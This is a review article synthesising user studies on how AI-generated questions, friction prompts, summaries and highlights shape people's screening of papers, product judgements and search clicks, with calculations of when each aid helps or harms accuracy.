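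*ReaderQuizzer* (Richards, 2023), a student project at New York University Abu Dhabi, lets readers decide whether to use AI-generated questions. When a student clicks a button, GPT-3.5 writes questions that test comprehension or invite analysis, and the tool places them beside the relevant passages of a paper. Students choose the type and number of questions. Richards hopes the questions will help them notice what they have not understood. Four undergraduates read with an early version for at least ten minutes and then said whether they found it helpful. Their feedback can help improve the design, but it cannot show that the tool improved comprehension.

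A critical prompt, sometimes called a provocation, challenges the AI's suggestion instead of testing the reader on the text. For example, a recommendation to exclude a paper might appear with the question "Does the abstract mention any participants that the summary leaves out?" The doctors' pop-up was a very general prompt of this kind. The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* was a stronger one. It reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, as one would expect from a challenge that accompanies good and bad suggestions alike. To help readers tell good suggestions from bad ones, a prompt has to be more persuasive when the suggestion is wrong, either because the system can estimate where it might have erred or because the prompt sends the reader to a passage that shows whether the suggestion is right.

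### When friction is worth having

If friction makes people less willing to accept any advice, whether it helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose it reduces the share of wrong advice that people accept by *a* and increases the share of right advice that they reject by *b*. For yes-or-no decisions where both errors are equally costly, it improves accuracy only if

p < a / (a + b)

where p is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. On the logic questions, colouring uncertain words changed the two shares by 18 and 14 percentage points, so it would help only if the AI were right in fewer than 56 per cent of disagreements. The implicit answer changed them by 19 and 8 points, which puts its limit at about 70 per cent.

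In the earlier example of 100 abstracts, the AI was right in 22 of 34 disagreements, or 65 per cent. If the changes carried over to that reader, the coloured words would lead to about one fewer correct decision, and the implicit answer to about half of one more. Neither offers much benefit for the extra time it takes. As models improve, p will tend to rise, and friction on every suggestion will more often do harm. A review team that considers a wrong exclusion much worse than a wrong inclusion could still justify friction on recommendations to exclude.

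Friction avoids this trade-off if it helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The best evidence that it can is the meal experiment, whose designs kept the full advice and explanation while giving people a chance to form their own view. The implicit answer left out the AI's final number, and many people responded by ignoring the advice altogether. Collins and colleagues' message compared the person with the AI on a whole topic, so it could help people decide whether to consult the AI on mathematics, but not judge whether a particular answer was right.

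The most promising way to add effort in screening is therefore probably a small task whose result bears on the decision. Before a tool displays "exclude, fewer than 20 participants", it could ask the reader to find the number of participants in the abstract. A reader who finds 40 has a reason to overrule the tool, and one who finds 12 can accept its recommendation with little further thought. An "Are you sure?" button takes less time but gives the reader nothing to compare with the recommendation.

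## How AI summaries change judgements and the opening of sources

A summary can influence a decision in two ways. It can frame the source, so that a researcher opens a paper already expecting it to be weak, or it can replace the source, so that the researcher decides without opening the paper. A researcher who opens the paper may still discover that the summary was misleading. Without that check, any error in the summary directly affects the decision.

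### Reading the summary first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured framing with product reviews. They preregistered their experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, and published it in September 2026. The 278 participants, all US adults, judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, as if buying each for a friend. They saw each product in three stages:

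1. They saw the title, picture and description from Amazon.
2. They saw either an AI summary of customers' reviews or four of the reviews themselves.
3. They saw whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants used five-point scales to rate how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. They were randomly assigned to see either the summaries or the reviews first, and each kept the same order for all four products.

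Wang and colleagues reworded Amazon's own AI summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The reviews were real customer reviews with either high ratings (four or five stars) or low ratings (one or two). For each participant, the summary and reviews agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

The measure of influence is the change in a rating immediately after a source appears, counted as positive if the rating moved in the direction of that source. On average, the summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points and their likelihood of buying it by 0.61. The averages hide large differences. These figures, calculated here from the published model, are for someone whose previous rating was average:

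| Shift towards the AI summary, in points | Feeling about the product | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary, before the reviews | 1.48 | 1.35 |
| Positive summary, before the reviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Negative summary, after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Positive summary, after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Showing the summary first added 0.50 points to its effect on feelings and 0.44 to its effect on buying. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones in either position, especially when they came first. This may be partly because sellers write flattering descriptions, so many ratings probably started above the midpoint of the scale and had more room to fall than to rise.

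The reviews shifted people's judgements about equally whether they came first or second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgement and that only reviews can displace an existing anchor. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided with the reviews, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In those cases, 46 per cent of the ratings of feeling stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 23 per cent after they read the reviews.

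Anchoring doesn't fully explain these results. If people relied mostly on whatever they saw first, the reviews should also have lost influence when they came second. Four detailed reviews may be more convincing than one paragraph, and a summary may add little for someone who has just read about the same camera's faults.

Participants seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary had more influence than the reviews in 27 to 28 per cent. The true gap may be wider, because the 27 to 28 per cent seems to include only cases where participants wrongly ranked the reviews higher. Adding the cases where they correctly ranked the summary higher would bring the figure to nearly 39 per cent.

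But helpfulness is different from influence. Someone might read a negative summary, lower their rating, and then read four reviews that agree with the summary. They may reasonably call the reviews more helpful because the reviews confirmed the summary's claims. The measure would still attribute the whole change to the summary, because the rating changed before they read the reviews. Some of what Wang and colleagues call "unrecognized reliance" could therefore come from how they measured influence. Still, the summaries clearly affected people who said they discounted them, including perhaps the participant who wrote "I listen to people over AI."

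### From product reviews to papers

Shoppers, like people screening documents, use a short generated text to judge longer material quickly. But reviews are opinions, so a summary of them has an obvious slant, whereas most summaries of papers describe a method and a finding. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the reworded summaries were more one-sided than real ones usually are. Since no rating was right or wrong, the experiment can show that the summaries influenced people, but not that people relied on them too much.

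The order effect seems the most likely to carry over. A summary that calls a study "small and preliminary" could lower a researcher's opinion of it, much as "disappointing battery life" lowers a shopper's opinion of a camera. This would matter most in open-ended triage, where researchers judge how interesting or convincing a paper looks. It should matter less in screening against criteria such as whether a trial included children, because these are matters of fact.

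The reviews' corrective effect is less likely to carry over to document screening. Everyone in the experiment had the reviews on screen and could read them in a minute or two. A researcher screening papers has to leave the list and open the paper, and may not do so if the summary has made it sound unpromising.

### Clicks in web search

The largest studies of whether people still open sources concern Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that often appear above its search results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read such summaries.

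Pew has also measured what people do after seeing an AI overview in Google's search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18 per cent of the searches produced an overview. People clicked a link cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

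Chapekis and colleagues could not show that the overviews caused people to click less, because Google chooses which searches get one. The differences remained after they adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits, but other features of the searches could still have contributed. They also collected the results pages in April, so some pages may have changed since the participants saw them. When Pew first published the findings in 2025, Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

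Agarwal and Sen (2026) answer much of this criticism with a randomised experiment from early 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 people install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed every overview for 374 of them, moving the other results up to fill the space, and left the page unchanged for 396. The rest used a conversational version of Google, and many of them dropped out. Over 95 per cent of the people in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure. The comparison below covers only searches for which Google produced an overview, whether or not the extension hid it.

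| | Without a summary | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that led to a click on a result | 15% | 8% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches without such a click | 54% | 72% |

The overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38 per cent, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 per cent. On searches that produced no overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked at similar rates. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) also found a substantial relative fall in search traffic to English Wikipedia after Google introduced the overviews.

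The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it. When the overview was further down, they made 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it. Agarwal and Sen caution that position may not be the cause, because Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of search. But the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a summary has more influence when people see it first.

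Fewer clicks are not necessarily a loss, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to visit another website once the answer is on the screen. Removing the overviews did not change how easy people said it was to find information, so the overviews seem to have helped them little. Neither study checked whether people got the right answer.

### Summaries above academic search results

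People using an academic search engine usually want the sources themselves, so a summary is less likely to replace them. Schott and colleagues' system summarised the top five results in a social-science search engine. They tested it in September 2025 with 10 social scientists and 20 students. Each person bookmarked relevant results while searching for ten minutes with the summary and ten minutes without it, once on a topic they knew and once on an assigned topic.

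| Average per person | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results clicked | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Results bookmarked | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Searches reworded | 4.73 | 4.27 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Usefulness of the system (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.37 |
| Confidence in choosing results (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.43 |

All four ratings favoured the summary, but none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The screen showed the first four lines, about half of the summary, and people expanded it only 0.97 times per task. Schott and colleagues suggest that the visible half was enough to give people a rough idea of the content. Some people may also have ignored the summary, and one said they never noticed it.

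The drop of 0.84 clicks, or 18 per cent, is smaller than the drop in web search. It came entirely from familiar topics, where the average fell from 5.81 to 3.86, while on assigned topics it rose from 3.36 to 3.81. Each of these averages comes from only about 15 people, so the difference between topics may well be noise. If it is real, one possible explanation is that people who know a field can judge a paper from a brief mention, while newcomers use the summary to find papers to open.

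Thirty people are too few to establish whether the interfaces differ in workload. Even when everyone tries both interfaces, a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about half a standard deviation. The observed difference in workload was 0.29 standard deviations. If the true difference is that size, the study had about a one in three chance of detecting it, and a new study would need about 94 people to have an 80 per cent chance.

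The results therefore leave open whether the summary reduced workload or clicks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for workload runs from a reduction of 12 points to an increase of 1.5. For clicks, assuming a moderate correlation of 0.5 between a person's two tasks, it runs from about 2.2 fewer to 0.6 more, so the summary might have halved the number of papers people opened or slightly increased it. A larger sample would have given a better estimate of clicks, but it would not have shown whether people chose well, because Schott and colleagues had no expert judgements of the bookmarked papers.

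Qlarify, which answered questions about a single abstract, reduced the time researchers spent in PDFs much more. An answer to a specific question can replace reading part of a paper, while a paragraph about five papers can do little more than help someone choose which to read.

### Errors that change a triage decision

Schott and colleagues also had three raters compare summaries with the records they described. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, each summarised the results of ten searches. The raters judged five of GPT-4o mini's summaries and two of Llama's to be fully correct. Their comments on the others fell into six categories:

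| Error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Description that the record does not support | 3 | 3 |
| Guess about how a result relates to the search | 3 | 0 |
| Result left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |
| Faulty formatting or language | 0 | 2 |

Ten searches are too few to estimate how common these errors are, but some errors are much more serious than others. Faulty formatting is only a nuisance. A wrong study number sends the reader to the wrong record, and an omitted result may cause the reader to miss a paper they needed. Software can catch wrong numbers and omissions by comparing the summary with the list of results, which Schott and colleagues recommend doing before the summary appears.

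Omitted limitations are harder to catch. A summary might correctly report that a treatment worked but leave out that the study had 14 participants or lasted only a week. Such details often come late in a paper, and some models give more weight to the beginning of a text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) divided product reviews and news interviews into thirds and measured how similar each third was to the summary. In 5.9 per cent of cases, the summary was markedly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. They did not test research papers, where a model may pick out the section on limitations.

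### Findings that become too general

Leaving out a limit often turns a finding about some people into a finding about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broader claim:

- A claim about a whole category replaces one about a certain number or share of people, as in "parental warmth is protective".
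- The present tense replaces the past, so that a drug that "reduced" pain in a trial now "reduces" it.
- A recommendation replaces a description, so that "patients benefited from therapy" becomes "therapy should be recommended".

Overall, the odds of finding a broad claim were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the odds were nine times as high in ChatGPT-4o's summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them.

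Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made matters worse, raising the number from 65 to 80. In the models where Peters and Chin-Yee could control the randomness of the output, reducing it to the minimum lowered the odds of a broad claim by 76 per cent.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of medical articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Any summary has to leave things out, but the comparison shows that people can shorten a paper without broadening its claims as often as the models did.

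These figures probably overstate the harm to triage. A change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation but will rarely affect whether someone keeps a paper, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The most common change, from a number or share of people to a whole category, is more serious. If a summary reduces a trial of 60 women over 70 to "exercise improves sleep", a reviewer looking for studies of older adults might wrongly exclude it.

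The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones still overstate what papers show. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted as new and asked current models whether anyone had already studied them. The search tool hid the accepted papers. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important part, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong.

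When Zyskind had the models check the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. So the models could recognise most of the errors but still made them when writing ordinary answers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but its ordinary answers made this clear only 8 per cent of the time. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

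A researcher who reads such an answer might abandon a good question or spend an hour on a paper that is only loosely related. Zyskind tested this effect only on other AI models playing the part of researchers, and people may react differently. The models rarely advised dropping a project, but they recommended explaining what the project added to earlier work much more often after an unclear answer (84 per cent) than after a clear one (23 per cent).

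Zyskind's remedy was a fixed template that stated the model's yes-or-no judgement first, then used the model's separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper left unanswered. With this template, 95 per cent of GPT-6-Astra's answers were clear. A triage tool could similarly check each criterion against the paper and build the summary from the results.

Readers are unlikely to spot an overstated finding from how it is written. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants could not reliably tell human-written abstracts from ones a model had edited or written. An overgeneralised sentence may even be easier to read than an accurate one because it has fewer qualifications.

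### Changes of tone

Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label the tone of each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.9 per cent of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and the most common change for product reviews was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, 1.4 per cent of product reviews went from negative to positive and 0.2 per cent from positive to negative. The four models tested for summarising were old and mostly small, and Phi-3-mini was much worse than the others on product reviews.

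Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that, in a later study by the same group, 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product in 52 per cent of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84 per cent. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy after reading the summaries, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62 per cent.

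This effect is very large but not typical. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones. The result shows how a badly slanted summary can affect people who don't see the original. Most ordinary summaries keep the tone of their source, so their average effect is probably much smaller.

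The direction of the bias also varies. UC San Diego attributes the result to positive framing, and Quan, in *Soft Deception by Design*, also found that AI summaries of reviews make them sound more positive than they are. But Alessa and colleagues found that models more often toned down praise, so a reader can't correct for the bias by assuming that every summary is too positive.

When a researcher is choosing which papers to read, the tone of a summary affects how strong a finding sounds. If "may suggest a benefit" in a paper becomes "demonstrates a benefit" in its summary, the researcher may give that paper priority over a better study with a more cautious summary. A summary that makes a solid result sound tentative could be worse, given how strongly negative summaries affected Wang and colleagues' participants. The researcher would probably skip the paper and so never discover that the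 summary was misleading.

### Learning from a synthesis or from its sources

A synthesis combines several sources into one account, so readers can use it to learn about a subject as well as to choose papers. They might learn more in the same time because it spares them repetition, or less because comparing sources and deciding what matters is part of how people learn.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. In *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (Liu, Hoeber and colleagues, 2026), the information scientist Jaime Arguello considers it an open question whether generative systems improve learning compared with systems that retrieve documents. Arguello describes a study by Urgo and colleagues in which people used a chatbot to learn about diffusion and osmosis. They used it to clear up particular confusions and test themselves, which a list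 of documents can't easily help with. But they also asked it to explain the difference between the two processes and tell them what was important to know, and they might have learned more by working these things out themselves.

In the closest comparison with measured results, an experiment by Cipriano and colleagues, blind and low-vision people remembered more topics, with fewer errors, after exploring linked documents than after using a chatbot. This favours reading the sources, but the chatbot only answered questions one at a time. A finished synthesis might have covered topics that people didn't think to ask about.

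Other experiments measured success at search tasks rather than learning. Schott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people using a chatbot worked faster, succeeded more often and visited fewer sources. They also cite a study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people using a search tool based on a language model saved time but were less accurate on hard questions that the model got wrong. A fair test of learning would give people equal time with either a synthesis or its sources, then test them some days later without either. It would also need to include syntheses with and without errors, since how well people learn from a synthesis might depend on its accuracy.

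### What summaries offer

The best-supported argument for summaries is that they save effort. In Schott and colleagues' study, mental demand was about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the summary was present. Mental demand was one of six parts of the workload score, and six independent comparisons have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Still, participants' comments also supported the argument. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, about a quarter preferred the one without, and the rest had no preference. Those who liked the summaries mostly mentioned speed or having a starting point, and one used them to check whether "my keywords were the right words".

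It is less clear whether summaries help people get through more documents. Schott and colleagues' participants bookmarked slightly fewer papers with the summary, and researchers using Qlarify viewed about as many abstracts as they did without it, even though a paragraph about five papers takes less time to read than five abstracts. People may spend the time they save thinking about each paper, or they may work at an easier pace, which is also a benefit after 150 abstracts.

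The evidence is stronger for an older kind of summary. Schott and colleagues cite experiments from 1998 to 2003 in which search engines showed the sentences from each document that best matched the query. Compared with generic previews, such as a document's first few sentences, these extracts helped people find more of the relevant documents, make fewer mistakes and judge documents without opening as many. Like highlights, the extracts used the documents' own words, so they were less likely to distort the meaning, but they could not combine several papers as a generated summary can.

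Showing a summary later can reduce the risk of framing while keeping much of its convenience. Wang and colleagues suggest putting it after some of the sources instead of before them. A screening tool could place the summary below the abstract, so reviewers can check it for details they missed. This would save less time than reading the summary alone, so it makes most sense for papers that a reviewer is about to exclude.

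## How AI highlights steer attention and belief

Reading tools highlight text for three reasons. Some mark the important parts of a source, such as the sentence that gives a paper's main result. Some mark the parts of an AI answer that come from the source, so that the reader can trace them. Others mark words to which the model gave a low probability, as a warning. Highlighting an unimportant passage wastes the reader's attention, highlighting sourced text can make a false answer more convincing, and a missing warning can make a false claim look safe.

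*Scim* (Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2023) cites eye-movement research in which about half of the points where readers' eyes came to rest were in highlighted text.

### How Scim chooses what to highlight

Scim is a tool for skimming research papers. Unlike the key sentences that Song and colleagues listed in a chat window, its highlights stay in place on the page, and unlike Qlarify's underlined phrases, they do not produce new text. It works in five steps:

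1. Scim splits the PDF into sentences.
2. A small language model classifies each sentence as describing the paper's objective, novelty, method or results, or as none of these. Each category has its own colour.
3. Simple rules remove labels that clash with the section, such as a "result" in the methods.
4. Scim gives priority to sentences in paragraphs that have no highlight yet, so that most paragraphs get at least one.
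5. The reader can raise or lower the number of highlights, in the whole paper or in one paragraph.

Labelling whole papers by hand proved slow and expensive, so Fok and colleagues trained the model partly on rule-based labels. For example, the rules labelled a sentence containing "novel" or "propose" as novelty. The model may therefore favour sentences that announce what the authors have done. None of the four categories covers limitations, so the model could easily fail to highlight a plain statement that a third of the participants dropped out.

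To test Scim's model, three freelancers each marked the significant sentences in 20 papers. Their choices differed from one another's (F1 score of 0.725), but the model's choices differed from theirs more (0.533). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system picks most of the right items and few wrong ones.

In tests of an early version, readers felt uncomfortable when they saw long passages without highlights, which led to the even spacing. Even spacing solves this problem but makes a highlight less informative, because a minor paragraph may get one just to fill a gap, while an important sentence in a crowded results section may not.

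### Answers inside and outside the highlights

Fok and colleagues tested Scim with 19 people who were used to reading papers on language technology. Each person answered multiple-choice questions about several papers, using Scim for some and an ordinary PDF reader for others. For half of the questions that counted, the answer was in a sentence that Scim highlighted.

| Average seconds to reach the right answer | PDF reader | Scim |
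|---|---|---|
| Answer in a highlight | 127.3 | 93.8 |
| Answer outside the highlights | 108.0 | 94.8 |

People using Scim took about a quarter less time when the answer was in a highlight, a statistically significant difference. When the answer was not highlighted, the difference was not significant, so the study found no sign that highlights slow people down in that case.

But the study is a weak test of whether highlights make people miss things. Participants had to keep skimming until they chose the right answer, so anyone who read only the highlights and guessed wrong found out immediately and went back to the paper. Participants also had a specific question that they knew the paper answered, and some searched for keywords. A researcher doing triage may stop after reading the highlights and never learn that the paper mentioned a serious flaw elsewhere.

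First answers are better evidence, because people gave them before any correction. They were right 80 per cent of the time with Scim and 76 per cent with the PDF reader, a difference that could be due to chance. But this comparison combines questions about text inside and outside the highlights, and only 38 first answers per interface concerned text outside them. A stronger test would allow only one attempt and include "the paper does not report this" among the choices.

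### Two weeks with Scim, and a public trial

In a second study, 12 graduate students skimmed papers of their choice for five to ten minutes a day over two weeks and kept a diary. They used an ordinary reader on the first day and Scim on the other nine. In 74 of 105 diary entries (70 per cent), they said the highlights had helped. The students found the highlights most useful in dense passages without figures and in papers outside their own field.

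The highlights could make people read more or less closely. One student who usually skimmed over results slowed down to read the highlighted ones. Another had little interest in a paper and read its highlights as a summary instead. Half of the students complained that highlighted sentences lacked context, and one described "more back and forth instead of a linear reading". Reading around a bad highlight may therefore not be enough to recover from it, because the sentence that explains it may be in another section.

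The diaries show how students used the tool and that they liked it, but not what they missed. One diary question asked which highlights had drawn their attention to something they might otherwise have overlooked. No student could have reported what the lack of a highlight had led them to overlook.

Fok also describes a much larger trial. Between August and October 2023, Semantic Reader, a public website for reading papers, gave a random half of its users a version with highlights for goals, methods and results. During the trial, 20,200 people read 42,700 papers for which highlights were available. About 19 per cent of these people actively used the feature, for example by clicking a highlight or a sidebar excerpt. Forty-nine people turned it off. People in the two halves did not differ significantly in how many papers they viewed or how far they scrolled.

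In the trial, highlights did not detectably increase the number of papers people got through, but they may have led people to read the same pages faster or look at different sentences on them. And if only a fifth of users paid attention to the highlights, a 10 per cent change in those users' reading would have changed the average by only 2 per cent.

Before the trial, Fok's team checked the highlights on 97 computer-science papers. About 61 per cent of the papers had at least one highlight containing stray text, such as a footnote or page number, and 54 per cent had a highlight that cut a sentence in the wrong place. The team then improved the software. Readers can see such errors, which look careless and may put them off the tool, but they can't see when the software has failed to highlight a sentence it should have.

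### What bad highlights cost in screening

The best evidence on missed and misleading highlights comes from an older study of screening. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), Ramírez, Baez and colleagues paid online workers to judge short texts. In two of the three tasks, workers read abstracts from a real literature review and decided either whether the paper studied adults over 60 or whether it involved technology for socialising online. In the third, they identified book reviews among Amazon product reviews.

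In the first experiment, 1,337 workers made about 14,000 judgements. Other workers had already highlighted the passages that supported their own decisions, and two researchers graded these highlights. A good highlight contained enough information for the right decision, a neutral one was no help, and a bad one could lead to the wrong decision. Good highlights appeared in 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent of the texts, depending on the group, and another group saw no highlights.

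Even when every highlight was useful, workers were not significantly more accurate than those without highlights. Bad highlights, on the other hand, seem to have done real damage. These are the F1 scores for the task about social technology, with a range where several groups saw that kind of highlight:

| Highlights on the abstract | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Good | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Neutral | 0.68 to 0.70 |
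| Bad | 0.18 to 0.55 |

Irrelevant highlights did little harm, presumably because workers could see that they didn't answer the question and kept reading. A bad highlight seems to answer the question, so readers may stop reading there.

The table probably exaggerates the harm from bad highlights. These highlights came from workers explaining their own decisions, so they may have been more common on confusing abstracts, which people would often misjudge anyway. F1 also tends to be lower in a set of abstracts that contains few relevant ones. Comparing whole groups of workers on the same task avoids these problems. Workers who saw only useless or bad highlights were significantly less accurate than those who saw only useful ones, but neither group differed significantly from workers without highlights.

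Good highlights made workers faster. In a second experiment with 255 workers and longer abstracts, about five in six abstracts had useful highlights. On pages of six abstracts, the median decision took 13.1 seconds with highlights and 23.4 seconds without. Median accuracy was 67 per cent either way. At that rate, the researcher with 200 abstracts would save about 34 minutes on one criterion. The comparison is imperfect because 41 per cent of the workers offered the highlighted version did the task, compared with 23 per cent of those offered the plain one. The workers who stayed without highlights may have been more careful.

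Speed can also be a bad sign. In the first experiment's social-technology task, workers shown only unhelpful highlights were the fastest group, at 18.5 seconds per abstract. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights. But then they should have taken about as long as workers shown no highlights, who took 32.5 seconds. Some may instead have believed the highlights or stopped trying.

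A third experiment used highlights from three algorithms of the time. Only 18 to 49 per cent of their highlights on abstracts were useful, and they did not improve accuracy. Current models would do much better, but any tool that searches for evidence on a criterion could still highlight text when there is no evidence to find. One of the algorithms, when asked where an abstract mentioned technology for socialising, highlighted something even if the paper had nothing to do with it. Ramírez and colleagues suggest highlighting what the paper is about instead, or nothing at all. For screening, a message that the tool found no relevant passage would be clearer than either, since a blank abstract could also mean that the software failed.

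### Highlights that show support for an answer

Highlights inside an AI answer affect belief more directly, because they suggest that the answer has a basis. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) is short for "highlighted chain of thought". A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step. The researchers had models repeat a question with the key facts marked, then answer it with matching marks wherever the answer used those facts. Each fact appears in the same colour in both places.

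Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether answers from 2024 models, including GPT-4o, were right. Each student judged ten answers to arithmetic problems or questions about a passage, with two minutes for each answer. The answers came from a pool in which half were right. Some students saw highlights in all ten answers, and the rest saw none.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
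| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students took a quarter less time with highlights, but they accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without highlights. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 on the signal-detection measure d′, so they had not just become more lenient.

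One of the wrong answers, for example, was about a passage that described three field goals by the same player in the last quarter of an American football match. The model highlighted and counted only two of them, so it answered "two". The highlighted facts were accurate, so checking them alone would not have revealed that the model had left out the third field goal.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect" when a student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, which is the pattern in the table. The true effects of highlights may therefore be smaller in both directions.

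### How the benefit depends on the model

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two rates into an overall accuracy:

P = M × H_c + (1 − M) × H_i

Here M is the share of answers that the model gets right, H_c is the share of right answers that people judge correctly, and H_i is the same for wrong answers. Highlights added 5.7 percentage points to H_c and took 17.4 from H_i, so they improve P only if

5.7 × M > 17.4 × (1 − M)

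This is true when M is above about 75 per cent. The table applies the students' rates to better and worse models.

| Model's accuracy | Correct verdicts, no highlights | Correct verdicts, highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 answers, no highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 answers, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 69 | 113 |
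| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 14 | 23 |

Nguyen and colleagues use this method to estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 points on average across 17 sets of questions. The estimate includes the separate benefit that models usually answered more accurately when they had to mark the facts. The estimated effect was negative despite this benefit on one set where the models were often wrong.

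The formula overstates how useful highlights are for checking a good model. Accepting every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would give 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.5 per cent for students checking with highlights. By the same rates, accepting every answer is more accurate than checking, with or without highlights, once the model is right more than about 78 per cent of the time. People check a good model's answers to catch its few mistakes, and they caught fewer with highlights. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, highlights do more good than harm only when the model is right more than about 94 per cent of the time.

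The break-even point is also uncertain. Judging by how much individual students varied, the improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance, while the loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

### When nobody notices the error

People can also miss errors in plain text. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from spring 2023. In the first, which had no highlights, 90 online workers chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no sources.

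People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per decision, while those using the search engine took 3.4 minutes. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four decisions. The fifth involved a Toyota. GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats folded down. On that decision, 47 per cent of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using the search engine.

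Search records show that 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 followed it without asking again to check. The other 24 chose correctly because the tool had given them correct information, often after they reworded the question or split it into simpler ones. The two groups gave their tools similar ratings for reliability.

In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a colour-coded warning with 120 participants. All of them used a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that provided a probability for each word of its answer. One group saw plain text. A second saw each measurement in red if the number's probability was 50 per cent or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw the red colouring but not the green.

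| Third decision, where the first AI answer was often wrong | Chose correctly |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

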